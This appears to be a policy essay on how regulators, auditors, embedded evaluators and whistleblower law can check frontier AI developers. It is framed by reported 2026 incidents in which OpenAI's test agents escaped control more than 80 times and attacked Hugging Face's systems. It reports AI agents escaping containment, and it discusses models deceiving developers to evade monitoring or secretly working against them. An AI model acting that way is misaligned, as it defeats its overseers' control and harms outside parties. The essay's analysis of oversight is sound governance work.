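| Cases at Meta and Google DeepMind | 2026 | The companies | Public: by 9 October | None announced |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents were escaping. Anthropic disclosed its own cases, but Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests involved dated back to April, at least three months before the announcement.

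Self-reporting is therefore limited even when a company is honest, because it can report only what it has noticed, and that depends on how hard it looks. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed attacks. A developer that had searched less thoroughly would have had fewer incidents to report and probably a better reputation.

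Aviation deals with this by promising not to punish most honest mistakes, but few governments have built anything similar for AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries from public information in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A promise of leniency would suit cases where the developer stopped an agent in time, but it is harder to justify once the agent has broken into somebody else's computers.

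In the compliance rule, an outside check can raise the chance of detection (p), the chance of punishment (q) or the penalty (s). Most checks on AI developers raise p, usually by making companies publish or report something.

### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act has set rules for makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies whose models pose the greatest risks must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from them. If the documents are not enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Act lets the office ask for access to the model's source code.

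etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could therefore have to pay €600 million, about eleven days' revenue.

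The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor the use of their models. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. A request for information falls well short of an inspection, but a company that misleads the Commission in its reply risks a fine.

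Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If courts accept this reading, the Commission could punish a developer after a model escapes but might have little say beforehand over how well the developer contains it.

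The EU also tries to influence what happens inside companies through a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". According to the code, signs of one include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, employees being able to challenge decisions about risk, and risk assessors having enough independence to do their work honestly. Staff should also say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and managers should act on what people report.

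This outside rule requires developers to have a professional ethos, much as West Germany's parliament required *Innere Führung* of its military officers. A developer could adopt that ethos only as a mask, as General Grashey said the German army had. But surveys and reporting channels leave records that the AI Office can request, and similar records helped the FAA's expert panel assess Boeing.

European law has not yet made European companies careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral, the leading European developer, last on safety. However, the institute published its ratings in July, before the European Commission could punish anyone for breaking the law.

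### State laws in America

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

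SB 53 lets California's attorney general enforce a company's own framework, but it does not send state inspectors into companies or set a standard that models must meet. State Assembly staff wrote that an earlier draft simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Breaking a framework can now have legal consequences, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

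The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition mainly concerns deaths and injuries, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An attack that only exposes another company's data may not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive developers' reports, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The benefit of the shorter deadline is limited because a developer must first notice the incident. If a developer took 40 days to notice that its agents had broken into a hospital's computers, the state would hear by day 55 under a 15-day deadline and by day 43 under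 a three-day deadline. If better monitoring halved the time the developer took to notice, the state would hear by day 35 even under the 15-day deadline.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It also wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the conduct. The court-ordered changes could matter more than the penalties, since the best results in policing were associated with court-appointed monitors who kept checking.

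Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges in the complaint that the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state will be able to question OpenAI's staff under oath, which would raise p whatever the verdict.

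California and Delaware also gained some influence over OpenAI when it changed its corporate structure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the change, counts twenty concessions that the two states' attorneys general obtained. In its view, the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not profit, when deciding on safety and security. This concession lets outside authorities shape decisions inside the company, as the EU's provision on risk culture does.

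### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to control its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator is then to examine the same controls, and an independent board committee is to oversee them.

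The accord carries no penalties and gives no public body access to the companies. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies will meet regularly to agree standards. INPO, the nuclear industry's own body, also began with companies setting standards for one another, but it was backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

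A broken promise might still have legal consequences. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and a company that promised an outside audit and never had one could face a similar accusation. The federal government may also do more. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a June order set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release, and a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027.

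### How an audit would work

The accord leaves open what an outside auditor should do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest answer. It proposes that auditors check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it.

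The proposal ranks audits in four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence they justify. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch any agent that left a test environment. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the best of current practice, an auditor tests a particular system and relies heavily on what the company tells her. At level 2 she sees more internal material, such as records of past alarms and of how managers handled them, and relies less on the company's word. At level 4 she could rule out any significant deception, such as the company withholding its worst records.

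Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for the most capable models generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies, but say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An honest auditor today therefore cannot rule out having been fooled by a determined company.

Auditors would need access to staff, training processes, models' inner workings and records of decisions. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company could correct factual errors in a report but not change its conclusions. The public might see a redacted version, while directors, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. Because models change within weeks, a finding would lapse when the conditions it depended on no longer held.

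To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Another body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American accountants. Several of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably gain business from such a system. The proposal could still be sound, but people outside these organisations should help set the fees and standards.

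Two California bills would put parts of such a system into law. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. That would reward companies for accepting inspection, but a lenient certifier could help a careless company defeat lawsuits from people it harmed. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill was in force in 2026.

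### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. An evaluator who sits among the engineers can follow a model's development and hear doubts that never reach a formal report. This access could raise p in the compliance rule more than any of the American laws. The evaluators cannot punish anyone, so their effect depends on what they are allowed to publish.

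Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

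Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Both had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would decide for themselves what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Developers and evaluators can disagree in good faith about a redaction, because the same detail may reveal how a model works and show why it is dangerous.

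On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of its tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

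The evaluators will see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, though OpenAI selects what each of them gets. They will not see the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

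Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that the company has too much say over what the assessors investigate. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It had already used outside testers for years, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that they guard against blind spots. The new agreements give outsiders more access than they had before, but still far less than an employee has. The rule about approaching Apollo will also discourage the worried employees an embedded evaluator most needs to meet.

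### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee who reports a hidden danger makes it more likely to be discovered, at almost no public expense, but may lose her career by doing so. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, or anyone in the company who has authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

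These protections leave gaps. An engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety may not be covered, even if she is the first to notice something wrong, and the law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or a private evaluator. In Europe, the EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office had already opened a confidential reporting channel.

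The gap for evaluators became important in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to Mowshowitz.

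Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company has good reason to stop people sending its secrets outside, and a member of the safety staff could do that carelessly. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. If many employees feel that way, the embedded evaluators will learn less, whatever their contracts allow. A legislature could help by adding accredited evaluators to the people staff may safely tell. Meanwhile, OpenAI's employees can go to the attorney general, whose office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

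### Objections to outside control

Critics say that regulators know too little to judge an AI developer. Governments struggle to match the salaries of people who could build the models themselves, and a government that relies on the company's experts may repeat the FAA's mistakes with Boeing. The Commission's answer is to build its own secure test environments and consult a scientific panel that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Qualified investigators also need enough time. The three outsiders who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

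Even the best-paid experts lack some of the knowledge that checks require. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. This limits every check that relies on testing models, including the developers' own, and is a reason to inspect things that people understand better, such as whether a test environment is properly sealed and whether anyone reads the alerts.

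Auditors who depend on their clients for work have a reason to please them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment suggests that a regulator could make auditors less dependent on their clients by changing how auditors are chosen and paid. The gain for AI might be smaller, because a claim about a model's intentions is harder to recheck than a chimney's emissions.

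Rules written for one generation of models may not suit the next. SB 53 defined a critical incident in 2025, and within a year AI agents had attacked another company in a way that may fall outside the definition. California's use of its nuisance law suggests that general duties last longer, but a company cannot easily tell in advance what they require. The EU tries to combine the two approaches by putting broad duties in the AI Act and details in a code that it can revise more quickly.

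Officials may also use inspection for political ends. In the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, a federal judge found that the government had punished the company for its speech. An official who could read a developer's training data and halt its next model would have stronger means of punishing it, and could also press the company to make its models favour the government. Governments can reduce this danger by separating the powers, so that independent auditors establish the facts, a regulator applies published standards, and a court can overturn the regulator's decision. But the judge's final ruling for Anthropic came about six months after the penalties, a long time for a company that is losing customers.

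AI regulators in the EU, California and New York answer to different voters, so a politician who captured one regulator would not control the others. The drawback is that developers have to follow several sets of rules. This protection depends on the states keeping their laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
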